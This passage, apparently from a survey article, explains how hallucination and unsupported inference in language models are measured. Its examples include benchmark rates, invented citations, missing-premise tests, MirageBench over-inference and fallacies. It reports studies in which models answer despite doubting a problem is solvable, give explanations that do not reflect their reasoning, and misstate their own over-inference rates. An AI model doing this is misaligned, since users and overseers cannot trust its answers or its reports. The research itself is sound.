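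The two Claude models show the same reversal as the invented example. Opus 5.5 has the lower hallucination rate, but Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers overall because it answers correctly more often. The two Gemini models show that a smaller denominator may explain only a little of a rise in the rate. Carbon answers ten points more of the questions correctly than Argon, so its rate is divided by fewer questions, but that alone would raise the rate only from 4% to about 5%. Most of the increase to 11% comes from additional wrong answers.

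### What the rate tells a user

A rate of 59% means that when GPT-6.2 Astra didn't produce the right answer to one of these questions, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time instead of abstaining or answering in part. It is not the share of all the model's answers that are false. The rate matters to someone who relies on the model to admit ignorance, but it is a poor guide to ordinary use, where questions are often easier, the model may be able to search the web, and the user rarely asks it to abstain when unsure.

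Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, because Fable 5.2 failed on about a fifth of the questions and Argon on about half. The questions Fable 5.2 failed on are probably harder on average, and they may include more on which a model's confidence in its answer is reasonable.

A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for a small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A program that always abstained would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that this net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in their original paper.

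Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.2 gives about 21 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about seven more wrong ones. Fable is better if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, as in the net score. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the two models are roughly equal, and if it does more harm than that, Carbon is better.

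News coverage tends to leave out these conditions. The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate", although Argon had a lower rate in the firm's launch report. Carbon leads the current list, but at its medium effort setting.

Developers publish their own rates. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within about three hours. OpenAI also lowered the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. Both sources show a large improvement from Sol to Astra, but comparing OpenAI's 2% for Astra with the 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon would not show which model invents more.

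### Splitting long answers into claims

A biography or a research summary contains many statements, so a single mark of right or wrong conveys little. Researchers usually proceed as follows:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name.
3. Search for evidence in a supplied document, an encyclopedia or the web.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
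5. Divide the number of unsupported claims by the number of all claims.

How an answer is split into claims affects the measured rate. For example, the sentence "Drug D, which has held a Canadian licence since 2024, helped 14 of the 20 adults in a hospital study" contains three supported claims about the study: it took place at a hospital, 20 adults took part, and the drug helped 14 of them. The licence and its date are unsupported. If they count as one claim, the unsupported rate is one in four, or 25%. If they count as two, it is two in five, or 40%. Adding obvious truths to an answer lowers the rate, because each one increases the total number of claims.

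The rate also depends on whether it is counted per claim or per answer. If 5% of claims are unsupported and errors occur independently, a summary with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In practice, errors may cluster in a few summaries, so fewer would be affected. The rate per claim is enough for an editor deciding how many statements to correct, but a lawyer who must check every memo that contains an error needs the rate per memo.

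### Checking claims against a document

When the user has supplied a document, the output is checked for faithfulness to it, and a program can do this in two ways. One uses an entailment model, which is trained on pairs of texts whose relation people have labelled. The model receives the document and one claim, and estimates the probability that the document entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The researcher sets the minimum probability of entailment for the claim to pass.

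A model judge is a general language model with written instructions to compare the two texts and give a verdict. It can handle simple arithmetic, such as converting "14 of 20" to "70%", and combine passages that are far apart. But its verdicts depend on the instructions. A judge told to accept "reasonable inferences" may pass claims that a judge told to accept only what the document states would reject.

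Tests of this kind, such as the document test in Google's FACTS Leaderboard, are often called grounding benchmarks. Another, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, covers legal work. According to Artificial Analysis, which runs it, AI agents complete 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, and a panel of three judges grades each piece of work against a list of criteria. The work is also checked against the task's source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a "material" hallucination receives no credit.

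Under this rule, a memo with one serious invention fails outright. This suits legal work better than averaging over claims, because one invented contract clause can make the whole memo useless, however many other sentences are correct. The resulting score is not a hallucination rate, because work can also fail by missing a criterion. Someone also has to decide which errors are material.

### Checking whether cited works exist

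An invented reference is easier to define than most hallucinations, since either the work exists or it doesn't. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched for invented references in 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They worked in four steps:

1. Software read the PDF files and extracted 741,656 references.
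2. A filter kept references that mentioned the conferences' own publications or the preprint server arXiv.
3. A program compared the title of each with several databases of published work. A title passed if it was at least 90% similar to a real one, so a 50-character title could differ by up to five characters. This left 4,104 suspicious references in 2,950 papers.
4. The researchers checked the suspicious references by hand and stopped at the first invented one in each paper.

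The study counted a reference as invented if no such work could be found, or if the closest match differed in at least two important details, such as the title and the authors. It found at least one invented reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). Of these, 154 were from EMNLP 2025, where they made up 3.7% of papers.

The study measures the share of papers with at least one invented reference. Because the researchers stopped at the first one in each paper, the rate per reference is known only to be at least 295 in 741,656, or 0.04%. The number of papers with invented references is also a minimum, since the filter excluded references to many other publications and the researchers did not count doubtful cases as invented.

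Checks by hand found an invented reference in only one in ten of the papers with a suspicious reference. Most of the false alarms occurred because the software had misread titles or failed to match them. The share was about 5% among papers with one suspicious reference, but all ten papers with nine or more contained an invented one. A conference could therefore use the software to decide which papers to inspect, but should not reject papers without checking them by hand.

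The study also doesn't measure how often language models invent references. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors may have copied a false entry from Google Scholar or reference-management software. Calculating a rate for models would require knowing how many references they had written, including those that authors caught and deleted. The sharp rise in one year makes AI a likely cause of much of the increase, but doesn't show where any particular false reference came from.

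### How far people agree

Automatic graders are validated against human judgement, so the quality of that judgement limits what researchers can conclude. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Agreement between annotators was high in 20, medium in 15 and low in two, by thresholds the reviewers chose from common practice. The other 27 did not report agreement.

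Slightly more than half of the 37 evaluations that reported agreement among annotators found a high level of it. Agreement is probably lower across all evaluations, because researchers who find low agreement have a reason not to report it. Many evaluations also gave annotators little guidance. Only six included examples in their guidelines, and one defined the absence of hallucination as "no stuff that is not factual".

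Raw percentages of agreement can flatter the annotators. If two people each mark 90% of claims as supported, they will agree on 82% of them even if they assign the marks at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two annotators agree on 90% of the claims, κ is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

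Schmidtová and colleagues note that disagreement between annotators may reflect real ambiguity in the text rather than carelessness, as with the caption labels on which five annotators were often divided. An automatic judge that must match a single "correct" label will then be marked wrong on cases where careful people differ. A judge that does match the label may only have learned one group's habits.

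This is a growing concern because model judges are cheap. The same review found one paper on hallucination that used them in 2023 and 40 in 2024, and it recommends validating them against people for each new task or dataset. Short factual answers are the easiest to judge, because deciding whether "28.0" matches "24.8" is much simpler than deciding whether a 30-page document supports a conclusion. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because it agreed with human graders better than three other models did.

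A judge's mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose that 2% of a model's claims are unsupported, and a judge catches them all but also wrongly flags 3% of the supported ones. The measured rate will be 4.9%, more than twice the true rate. A change from 4% to 2% in a published rate could therefore come from a change of judge.

### What happens to an unsupported conclusion

The procedures treat invented answers and unsupported inferences very differently. The table applies the procedures to three statements about drug D from a summary of the migraine study, assuming that the drug has no Canadian licence.

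| Procedure | C, the Canadian licence | D, migraine is more common in women | E, most adults with migraine improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | An error, if a question concerns the licence | Right, if a question concerns it | Does not arise |
| Claims checked against the web | An error | Supported | Depends on what other studies found |
| Claims checked against the study | An error | An error | An error |
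| Cited works checked for existence | Not examined | Not examined | Passes, if it cites the real study |

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience never test a conclusion like E, because every question has a fixed answer and the model receives no evidence from which to generalise. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% therefore does not show how often it draws conclusions that are too broad. The check on references also misses such conclusions, because a report can cite the migraine study correctly and still claim that it proves far more than it does.

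Checking claims against the study catches E, at least if the judge is strict, but E usually ends up in the same category as C and D. Human evaluation has the same limitation. Most of the evaluations Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed compared output with a source, and only seven used outside knowledge, so their annotators could have noticed an overbroad conclusion. But 24 treated hallucination as a single phenomenon, and another 12 recorded only which of two labels applied. A few researchers instead grade how far a restated conclusion goes beyond the original.

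Splitting a text into claims can remove the error. Suppose a model writes, "Most adults with migraine improve on drug D, because 14 of 20 did in one study." This becomes two claims, one about most adults and one about the 20. If a large trial has found that most adults do improve, both claims will pass a check against the web. The error is the inference from 20 people to most adults, which the word "because" expressed and neither claim contains.

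## Unsupported inference: conclusions that go beyond the premises

An unsupported inference is a conclusion that is stronger or broader than its premises allow, even if the premises and the conclusion are both true. To recognise one, a reader needs the premises, the conclusion and a standard for how much support is enough.

### Neighbouring errors

Statement E, that most adults with migraine improve on drug D, starts from a real finding, unlike an invented answer such as statement C about the drug's Canadian licence, which has no premises.

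A false conclusion can also come from good reasoning. Suppose a model misreads the study, writes that six of the 20 patients improved and concludes that 30% did. The inference is valid because six is 30% of 20, and correcting the premise would correct the conclusion. Judging an inference therefore means assuming the premises are true and checking whether the conclusion follows. E fails this test even though its premise is true.

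A conclusion that the model marks as a guess, such as "Drug D might help other patients too", may be reasonable because it is a much weaker claim than E.

Finally, a model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached the answer. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which such explanations looked plausible but didn't reflect the actual reasoning. An inaccurate explanation doesn't change whether the premises support the answer. If a model says it divided 14 by 20 when it actually copied "70%" from another text, its account of its method is false, but the figure still follows from the study.

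### Who sets the threshold

Premises can support a conclusion to different degrees, so a conclusion counts as unsupported when its probability given the premises is below a threshold. In deduction the threshold is 1. In other kinds of inference, it depends on how much harm a false conclusion would do.

The person who will act on the conclusion is therefore best placed to set the threshold t, and could do so in the question. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, telling a model that it will lose three points for a wrong answer sets t at 0.75. But few users specify a threshold. In research, the designers of a test set it for everyone, either by writing questions that require deduction or by giving a judge a phrase such as "a natural one-step inference". In the second case, the threshold depends on how the judge interprets the phrase.

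Often nobody can calculate r, as with the conclusion that the drug caused the improvement (statement F). It is sensible to treat such a conclusion as unsupported until someone supplies the missing comparison group.

### Four names

Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, classify hallucinations by the remedy that helps. Supplying information helps with "knowledge-based" hallucinations, and improving the reasoning helps with "logic-based" ones. In a logic-based hallucination, "the generated content may be factually correct", but a bad inference makes the result unreliable. The survey first defines hallucination as plausible content that conflicts with facts or instructions. A true conclusion reached by a bad inference may conflict with neither, so it may not fit this definition. A later definition in the survey adds logical inconsistency.

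*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) uses "over-inference" for claims about a user that go "beyond what available evidence supports". Zhu and colleagues use "epistemic overreach" for an explanation that "implies more than the available sensing evidence can justify". The sensing evidence comes from phones and wearable devices.

| Name | Can a true claim count? | Do invented facts count? |
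|---|---|---|
| Logic-based hallucination | Yes | No, they are knowledge-based |
| Over-inference | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic overreach | Yes | Yes |

Under all three definitions, an output can contain the error even if its final answer is correct. The definitions differ on whether invention counts, so a count of over-inferences will include both C and E, while a count of logic-based hallucinations will leave out C.

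"Reasoning hallucination" is the least precise of the names because it could refer to either factual errors or inconsistencies in a model's written reasoning. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) report both in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. A false date in the third line of a calculation is an invented answer that occurs during reasoning, while a third line that doesn't follow from the second is a faulty inference.

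### When a premise is missing

The threshold for unsupported inference is clearest in mathematics, where an answer either follows from the premises or doesn't. Researchers can take a solvable problem, remove information the solution needs, and test whether a model detects the omission.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define such problems formally. Let P be the premises, Q the question and F(P, Q) the set of answers to Q that P entails. Removing one premise leaves a smaller set P′. The result is a missing-premise problem if

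|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

where the bars mean the number of answers in the set. For example, someone who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week runs 540 metres. Without the length of the sprints, many totals are possible and the premises entail none of them, so the number of entailed answers falls from one to zero.

The team removed a number from each of 582 school mathematics problems and checked by hand that each had become unsolvable. They counted how often a model pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. OpenAI's o1 did so for 55.7% of the problems, GPT-4o for 46.9% and DeepSeek R1 for 16.5%. Models did much better when the gap was obvious. When the team paired a story about cookies with a question about pencils, GPT-4o objected 96% of the time and R1 84%. On 58 competition problems with a premise removed, GPT-4o's rate fell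 to 15% and R1's to 4%.

R1 often seemed to notice that a problem might be unsolvable and answer anyway. In 95.5% of its responses to the 582 problems, its written reasoning expressed doubt that the problem was solvable, on average by the second step. It used about 3,200 tokens per problem, compared with 1,200 for the intact versions. The 95.5% should be compared with the rate for intact problems, because a model that doubts everything will also doubt the unsolvable ones. Even so, the difference between 95.5% and 16.5% is too large to explain by a simple failure to notice.

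*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes more kinds of response. One of its 274 problems was originally about a ten-question contest in which a right answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. Olivia answers every question and scores 29. If x is the number she gets right, then 5x − 2(10 − x) = 29, so x = 7. In the altered version, answers still gain or lose points, but the amounts are missing. The table shows how the team would score five possible responses.

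| Response to the altered problem | Score |
|---|---|
| "Seven" | 0 |
| "Assuming 5 points for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, seven" | 25 |
| "The problem doesn't give enough information" | 50 |
| "(29 + 10b) ÷ (a + b), if a right answer earns a points and a wrong one loses b" | 75 |
| "How many points does each answer gain or lose?" | 100 |

GPT-5 had the highest average score among the existing models tested, at 20. Declining, giving a formula and asking all score at least 50, so GPT-5 did one of these at most 40% of the time. In at least 60% of its responses, it gave a definite answer that the problem didn't support. By the same calculation, DeepSeek R1, which averaged 6, did so in at least 87% of its responses. GPT-5 was also the judge, but three human experts agreed with about 98% of its labels in a sample of its own responses. The models in both tests are now some way behind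 the best ones, so the rates are better evidence of how the error works than of how common it is today.

The ranking of responses is a choice. A user who can't reply to a question may prefer the formula. Openly stating a likely assumption can also be more useful than declining, though it earns only 25.

Another result suggests that models often fail to mention a gap because their instructions don't invite them to. Tong and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, only on solvable problems. On a separate set of unanswerable problems it averaged 9, so it declined, asked or gave a formula at most 18% of the time. When the instructions told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it scored 74% on a simpler test of whether it did so. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, inviting models to admit uncertainty also removed most of the confident, persistent errors about facts.

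These problems also show that whether an error counts as invention or unsupported inference can depend on how much the model writes down. A model that answers only "seven" has made an unsupported inference, because the number doesn't follow from the incomplete problem. If it also writes "a right answer earns 5 points" as though the problem had stated it, it has invented a premise and reached the same answer by valid algebra.

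### Rules with exceptions

Most everyday reasoning follows looser rules than mathematics does. "Birds fly" is a generic, a general statement without a quantifier such as "all" or "most", and it is true even though penguins don't fly. From "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", one can tentatively conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw the conclusion if one learns that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call such a conclusion defeasible. If the first premise were "All birds fly", which allows no exceptions, the conclusion would follow deductively.

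Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether 28 models respect this difference. They asked about the same inference in three ways, with 20 examples of each. For the basic pattern, the one in the Tweety example, the average results were:

| Rule | Question | Right answer | Models answering correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cats are cute" | Can we tentatively infer that Chuck the cat is cute? | Yes | 80.5% |
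| "Cats are cute" | Does it deductively follow? | No | 25.1% |
| "All cats are cute" | Does it deductively follow? | Yes | 74.8% |

The models therefore accepted the deduction about 75% of the time whether or not the rule contained the word "all". Either they treated "cats are cute" as a strict rule, or they largely ignored the word "deductively". A tendency to say yes could explain some of this result but not all of it, because models correctly rejected the tentative conclusion 87% of the time when the premises stated outright that the individual was an exception.

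A model that treats a generalization as a strict rule would make unsupported inferences. For example, given "Drug D reduces migraine attacks" and "Ana takes drug D", it would conclude that Ana is certain to have fewer attacks.

The right answers come from expert judgements in the literature on this kind of logic, and some of them are debatable. For example, experts accept that "Adults have driving licences" and "Mary doesn't have a driving licence" support the tentative conclusion that Mary isn't an adult. Suppose that a town has 800 adults, 80% of them with licences, and 200 children. Of its 360 people without a licence, 200 are children, so the conclusion has a probability of only 56%. A model that rejects it may require a higher probability than the experts do. The test also includes no model released after 2024, and the best one it includes, Claude 3 Opus, answered 96.5% of the less controversial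 tentative questions correctly.

### Three facts about a user

Sun and colleagues built MirageBench to measure how far models go beyond what they know about a person. Each of its 150 imaginary users has a profile of 15 attributes, but the model receives only three facts. One user has mentioned working as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, enjoying rock climbing last weekend, and having a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. The model then performs six writing tasks for the user, such as suggesting a birthday gift.

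A judge, Claude Opus 4.7, extracts every claim about the user from the response and sorts it into one of four classes. The table gives an example of each and its average share across the 12 models tested.

| Class | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded: restates a fact | Enjoys rock climbing, from "I went rock climbing last weekend and it was amazing!" | 25.9% |
| Reasonable: one common-sense step | Might be a night owl, from a message about watching anime until 4 am | 32.5% |
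| Stereotype: relies on a group association | Has a modern, functional apartment, because the user is a software engineer | 10.5% |
| Fabricated: no basis | Wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure, from climbing and a cat | 31.1% |

The over-inference rate is the share of claims in the last two classes:

over-inference rate = (stereotype + fabricated) ÷ all claims

Across 143,616 claims, the rate ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Claims are classified regardless of whether they match the hidden profile, so a correct guess still counts as over-inference.

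About three quarters of what the benchmark calls over-inference is fabrication, often an invented answer about a person. The stereotype class is much closer to unsupported inference, because the model starts from a real fact, the user's job, and draws too strong a conclusion from it. On that reading, clear unsupported inferences make up about a tenth of the claims. The boundary between the two classes is uncertain, though. When a human annotator labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's labels, the two disagreed most often over whether a claim was a stereotype or a fabrication.

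The annotator agreed with the judge on 89.8% of the 400 claims (κ = 0.863), and on 95.0% (κ = 0.900) when asked only whether a claim was an over-inference. When they disagreed on this, the judge was usually more lenient. The sample contained 100 claims from each class, but the classes aren't equally common in the full set. Adjusted for this, the average over-inference rate would be about 46% by the annotator's standard, instead of 41.6%. With only one annotator, we can't tell how much another careful person would agree. A stricter reader might also reclassify some "reasonable" claims, since a single late night is weak evidence that someone is a night owl.

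### Tasks that ask for invention

The over-inference rate depends heavily on the task.

| Task | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
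| Choose a birthday gift | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 59% for the home. No model could describe the home from the three facts. But the user asks what the model *thinks* the home looks like, which invites a guess, and every task includes an instruction to be "specific and personalized". A model that guesses hasn't necessarily mistaken its guess for knowledge.

The judge's instructions also exclude the request itself as evidence. Someone who asks for a dating profile presumably wants to meet someone, and someone who asks for a weekend itinerary is presumably considering a trip, but both claims count as over-inference. Sun and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a real system has no special access to what a user intends. They acknowledge that the rule makes the rates for such tasks an upper limit. This concern applies less to the birthday gift task, where a model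 could rely on the user's stated interests and more than a quarter of its claims were still over-inferences.

The recommendation letter's 48% rate is more worrying than the home description's 58%, because an employer can't tell that the model made up the letter's "exceptional leadership", while the user can see at once that a description of their home is wrong. The test doesn't include a version of each task in which the user asks the model to rely only on the three facts, which would help to show whether the model adds details because the task calls for them or by mistake.

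When the researchers directly asked models to list what they could infer from the facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. This measure differs from the over-inference rate, but it suggests that models can be much more careful when inference is the task.

Models also classified the claims in their own responses. Those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it according to the judge. Qwen3-8B reported 13% and the judge found 48.7%, while Kimi K2.5 reported 58% and the judge found 43%. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.60, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. The two rates also have different denominators. For example, GPT-5.5 found about 34 claims in each of its responses, while the judge found 12. These results don't support choosing one model over another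 because of its low self-reported rate. Self-reports were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. For all 12 models, they distinguished responses with high judged rates from those with low ones better than chance, though only barely for Qwen3-8B.

An unsupported inference does more damage if a system stores it. In a small trial with two users and eight rounds of conversation, GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125. Growth was to be expected, because the instructions were to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, but GPT-5.5 also kept "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Later answers can then follow logically from a false premise, so checking their logic won't reveal the error.

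### Explaining a bad day

Zhu and colleagues studied explanations of sensor data, where models have many observations but little evidence of causes. They took records of American college students' activity, sleep and mood from three datasets and picked days that fell well below the student's recent average. Three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5-nano, wrote 14,922 explanations of what might have happened.

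Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each explanation by answering 16 yes-or-no questions, divided into five groups. A yes meant that it found overreach. The table shows how often it answered yes when the models received no special instruction to stay within the evidence. The ranges cover the three datasets.

| Type of overreach | Example | Questions answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Blaming stress when nothing in the data shows it | 30–39% |
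| Confidence | Presenting a speculation as established | 23–26% |
| Diagnostic | Inferring burnout or depression from low activity | 17–22% |
| Missing context | Treating missing data as a sign that the day was normal | 2–4% |
| Timing | Using a later event to explain an earlier one | About 0% |

Across all 16 questions, the average was 14% to 17%, or between two and three questions per explanation. The share of explanations that overreach could be much higher, because an explanation whose only fault was wrongly diagnosing depression would score just 6%. However, one sentence that names stress as the cause can count several times, since separate questions cover unsupported causes, treating an association as a cause, and speculative mechanisms.

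The models usually described the data correctly and then added a cause. Giving them more data didn't reliably reduce these unsupported inferences. In one dataset, adding phone use, conversations, classes and deadlines left the average score unchanged. In the other two, the average fell, mostly because Llama's score dropped almost to zero. GPT-5-nano's score rose slightly in all three. A deadline in the calendar makes "stress about coursework" a more plausible explanation, but it doesn't show that the student was stressed. A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is good, because a response that only lists the measurements, without explaining them, would also score low.

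Telling the models to stay within the evidence and express uncertainty lowered the average score by about 40%. Zhu and colleagues argue that cautious wording isn't enough, and that "may suggest stress" still overreaches if nothing in the data points to stress. By naming only stress, the phrase implies that the data favour it over illness, bad weather or a phone left at home, even though its literal claim is very weak. A hedged explanation is reasonable if the evidence does favour it, or if the model presents it as one of several possibilities the data can't distinguish.

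People also find it hard to judge what counts as overreach. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 100 explanations and agreed only 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach. They agreed on 86% of individual questions, but two people who each answered yes at random to 15% of the questions would agree on about 75%. This check didn't compare the researchers with the judge, so it doesn't establish how closely the judge's 14% to 17% matches what a person would find.

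## Names from logic and rhetoric: hasty generalisation and other fallacies

Logicians have catalogued bad inferences since Aristotle, who described 13 kinds in *On Sophistical Refutations*. Some writers on AI want to use this vocabulary for language models' mistakes. Maleki and colleagues, for example, recommend "hasty generalisation" as one replacement for "hallucination".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is. In everyday speech, the word often means a popular false belief. A model that repeats the myth that Edison invented the light bulb states a fallacy in the everyday sense but not in the logician's sense, because it gives no argument.

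### Faults of form and faults of content

A formal fallacy is an argument whose pattern is invalid, whatever its subject. Aristotle observed that people with a fever are hot, but someone who is hot need not have a fever. A reader who knows no medicine can find the fault in concluding that a hot person has a fever by replacing the words with letters: if P then Q; Q; therefore P. Logicians call this affirming the consequent.

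Whether an argument is an informal fallacy depends on its content and context. Generalising from some passengers on a bus to the rest is reasonable for their direction of travel but not for their birthdays. Both arguments are deductively invalid, so deductive validity can't distinguish the reasonable one from the fallacious one.

The table applies six traditional names to the migraine study, in which 14 of 20 adults at one hospital had fewer attacks while taking drug D.

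| Name | Example | What the argument lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty generalisation | 14 of 20 patients improved, so most adults with migraine improve on the drug (statement E) | Enough cases, and cases typical of the rest |
| Post hoc ("after this, therefore because of this") | The patients improved after starting the drug, so the drug caused the improvement (statement F) | Grounds for ruling out other causes |
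| Appeal to ignorance | The study mentions no side effects, so the drug has none | Evidence that someone looked and would have found them |
| Affirming the consequent | If the drug works, patients who take it improve. They improved, so it works | Grounds for thinking they would not have improved anyway |
| Illicit conversion | Everyone in the study who improved took the drug, so everyone who took it improved | Any support for the reversed statement |
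| Non sequitur ("it does not follow") | 14 of 20 patients improved, so the drug has a Canadian licence | Any connection between premise and conclusion |

The illicit conversion has a true premise, because all 20 patients took the drug, and a false conclusion, because six of them did not improve.

The names overlap. The inference to F counts as post hoc or affirming the consequent, depending on how one writes it out, and "non sequitur" is broad enough to cover most of the other entries. An invented answer and a bad inference can also differ by a single word. In the table's example, the Canadian licence is an invention on its own, but putting "so" in front of it makes it the conclusion of an argument. Nobody would find that argument persuasive, so by the encyclopedia's definition it hardly counts as a fallacy.

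### Hasty generalisation in numbers

Hasty generalisation isn't on Aristotle's list of fallacies. According to the encyclopedia, an early version appears in the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which warned against incomplete induction. The name now usually covers two faults, having too few cases and having unrepresentative ones, and E could be accused of both. The logicians Gabbay and Woods give a standard list of 18 "presumed errors", which has separate entries for "hasty generalization" and "biased statistics".

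Statisticians can measure the first fault. Suppose that the 20 patients were a random sample of all adults with migraine. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the improvement rate among all such adults, by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. Edwin Wilson's formula, published in 1927, suits small samples:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

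Here p is the observed rate, 0.7, n is the number of patients, 20, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives

(0.796 ± 0.223) ÷ 1.192

or about 48% to 85%. The range includes rates below half, so by this standard even a random sample would not establish that most adults improve.

It would come close, though, since with 15 improvements instead of 14 the interval would start at 53%. Someone who first treated every possible rate as equally likely, and then saw 14 improvements in a random sample of 20, would put the probability that the true rate is above half at about 96%. Whether E is hasty because of its sample size therefore depends on how certain the reader needs to be.

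The second fault is more serious, and no interval repairs it. The formula accounts only for luck in drawing the sample, and the patients of one hospital are not a random sample of anyone except, at best, that hospital's patients. Suppose that hospitals treat the tenth of adults with migraine whose attacks are worst, that 70% of these patients improve on the drug, and that only 40% of everyone else would. The overall rate is then

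0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40% = 43%

so E is false. A study of 2,000 hospital patients would produce a very narrow interval around 70%, and E would still be false.

### Reversed rules

Models sometimes get a general rule the wrong way round. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave models some facts and observations and asked for hypotheses to explain the observations. They used made-up categories to stop models from relying on what they had learned in training. In a simple puzzle, Amy, Pamela and Jerry are "dalpists", and all three are also "rompuses". The intended answer is that all dalpists are rompuses, but some responses to puzzles of this kind said that all rompuses are dalpists. The paper illustrates the mistake with a model that answers "all mammals are cats" when the right rule is "all cats are mammals".

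This resembles illicit conversion, except that the models had to infer a rule from individual cases instead of being given one to reverse. The reversed rule may fit those cases well. In the paper's full example of the error, the facts establish that nine named individuals are dalpists, and the observations describe only three of them as rompuses. All three known rompuses are dalpists, so the reversed rule, that all rompuses are dalpists, has no known exception. It counts as an error because it doesn't explain the observations. For example, it doesn't explain why Amy, who is a dalpist, is also a rompus.

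At every level of difficulty, the most common error was adding an unnecessary hypothesis, not reversing a rule. An example is proposing both "every gomper is rainy" and "every dropant is rainy" when the puzzle already stated that dropants are gompers. The second hypothesis is redundant, but it follows from the first. Sun and Saparov class reversed rules separately from "hallucinated entities", as when a model answered that Mary was a "dolphant", a category that the puzzle never mentioned.

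### Believable conclusions

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. One example argues that roses are flowers because all flowers need water and roses need water. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. The same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that mice are insects, because all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen. People accept the argument about roses more readily than the one about mice, a tendency that psychologists call belief bias and AI researchers often call a content effect.

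Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, took both examples from earlier work and tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. On average, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and belief supported the same answer than when they conflicted. Twelve of the 14 models were more accurate when the two agreed, but the gap was under two points in the four most accurate models.

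The larger gaps are hard to interpret. Many of the syllogisms use nonsense words such as "blargs", and the study groups their conclusions with the unbelievable ones. As a result, 64 of the 82 items on which logic and belief "agree" are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 on which they "conflict". A program that labelled every syllogism invalid, whatever its content, would be right much more often on the first group and so would appear to have a large belief bias.

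| | Right when logic and belief agree | Right when they conflict | Valid syllogisms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 54% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 35% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 75% | 93% |
| Program that always answers "invalid" | 78% | 26% | 0% |

Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest gap, behaved much like that program. Gemma 3 27B accepted too many syllogisms and had a gap in the opposite direction. The study is good evidence that the best models of 2025 could judge short syllogisms almost perfectly, but weak evidence that belief swayed the less accurate models.

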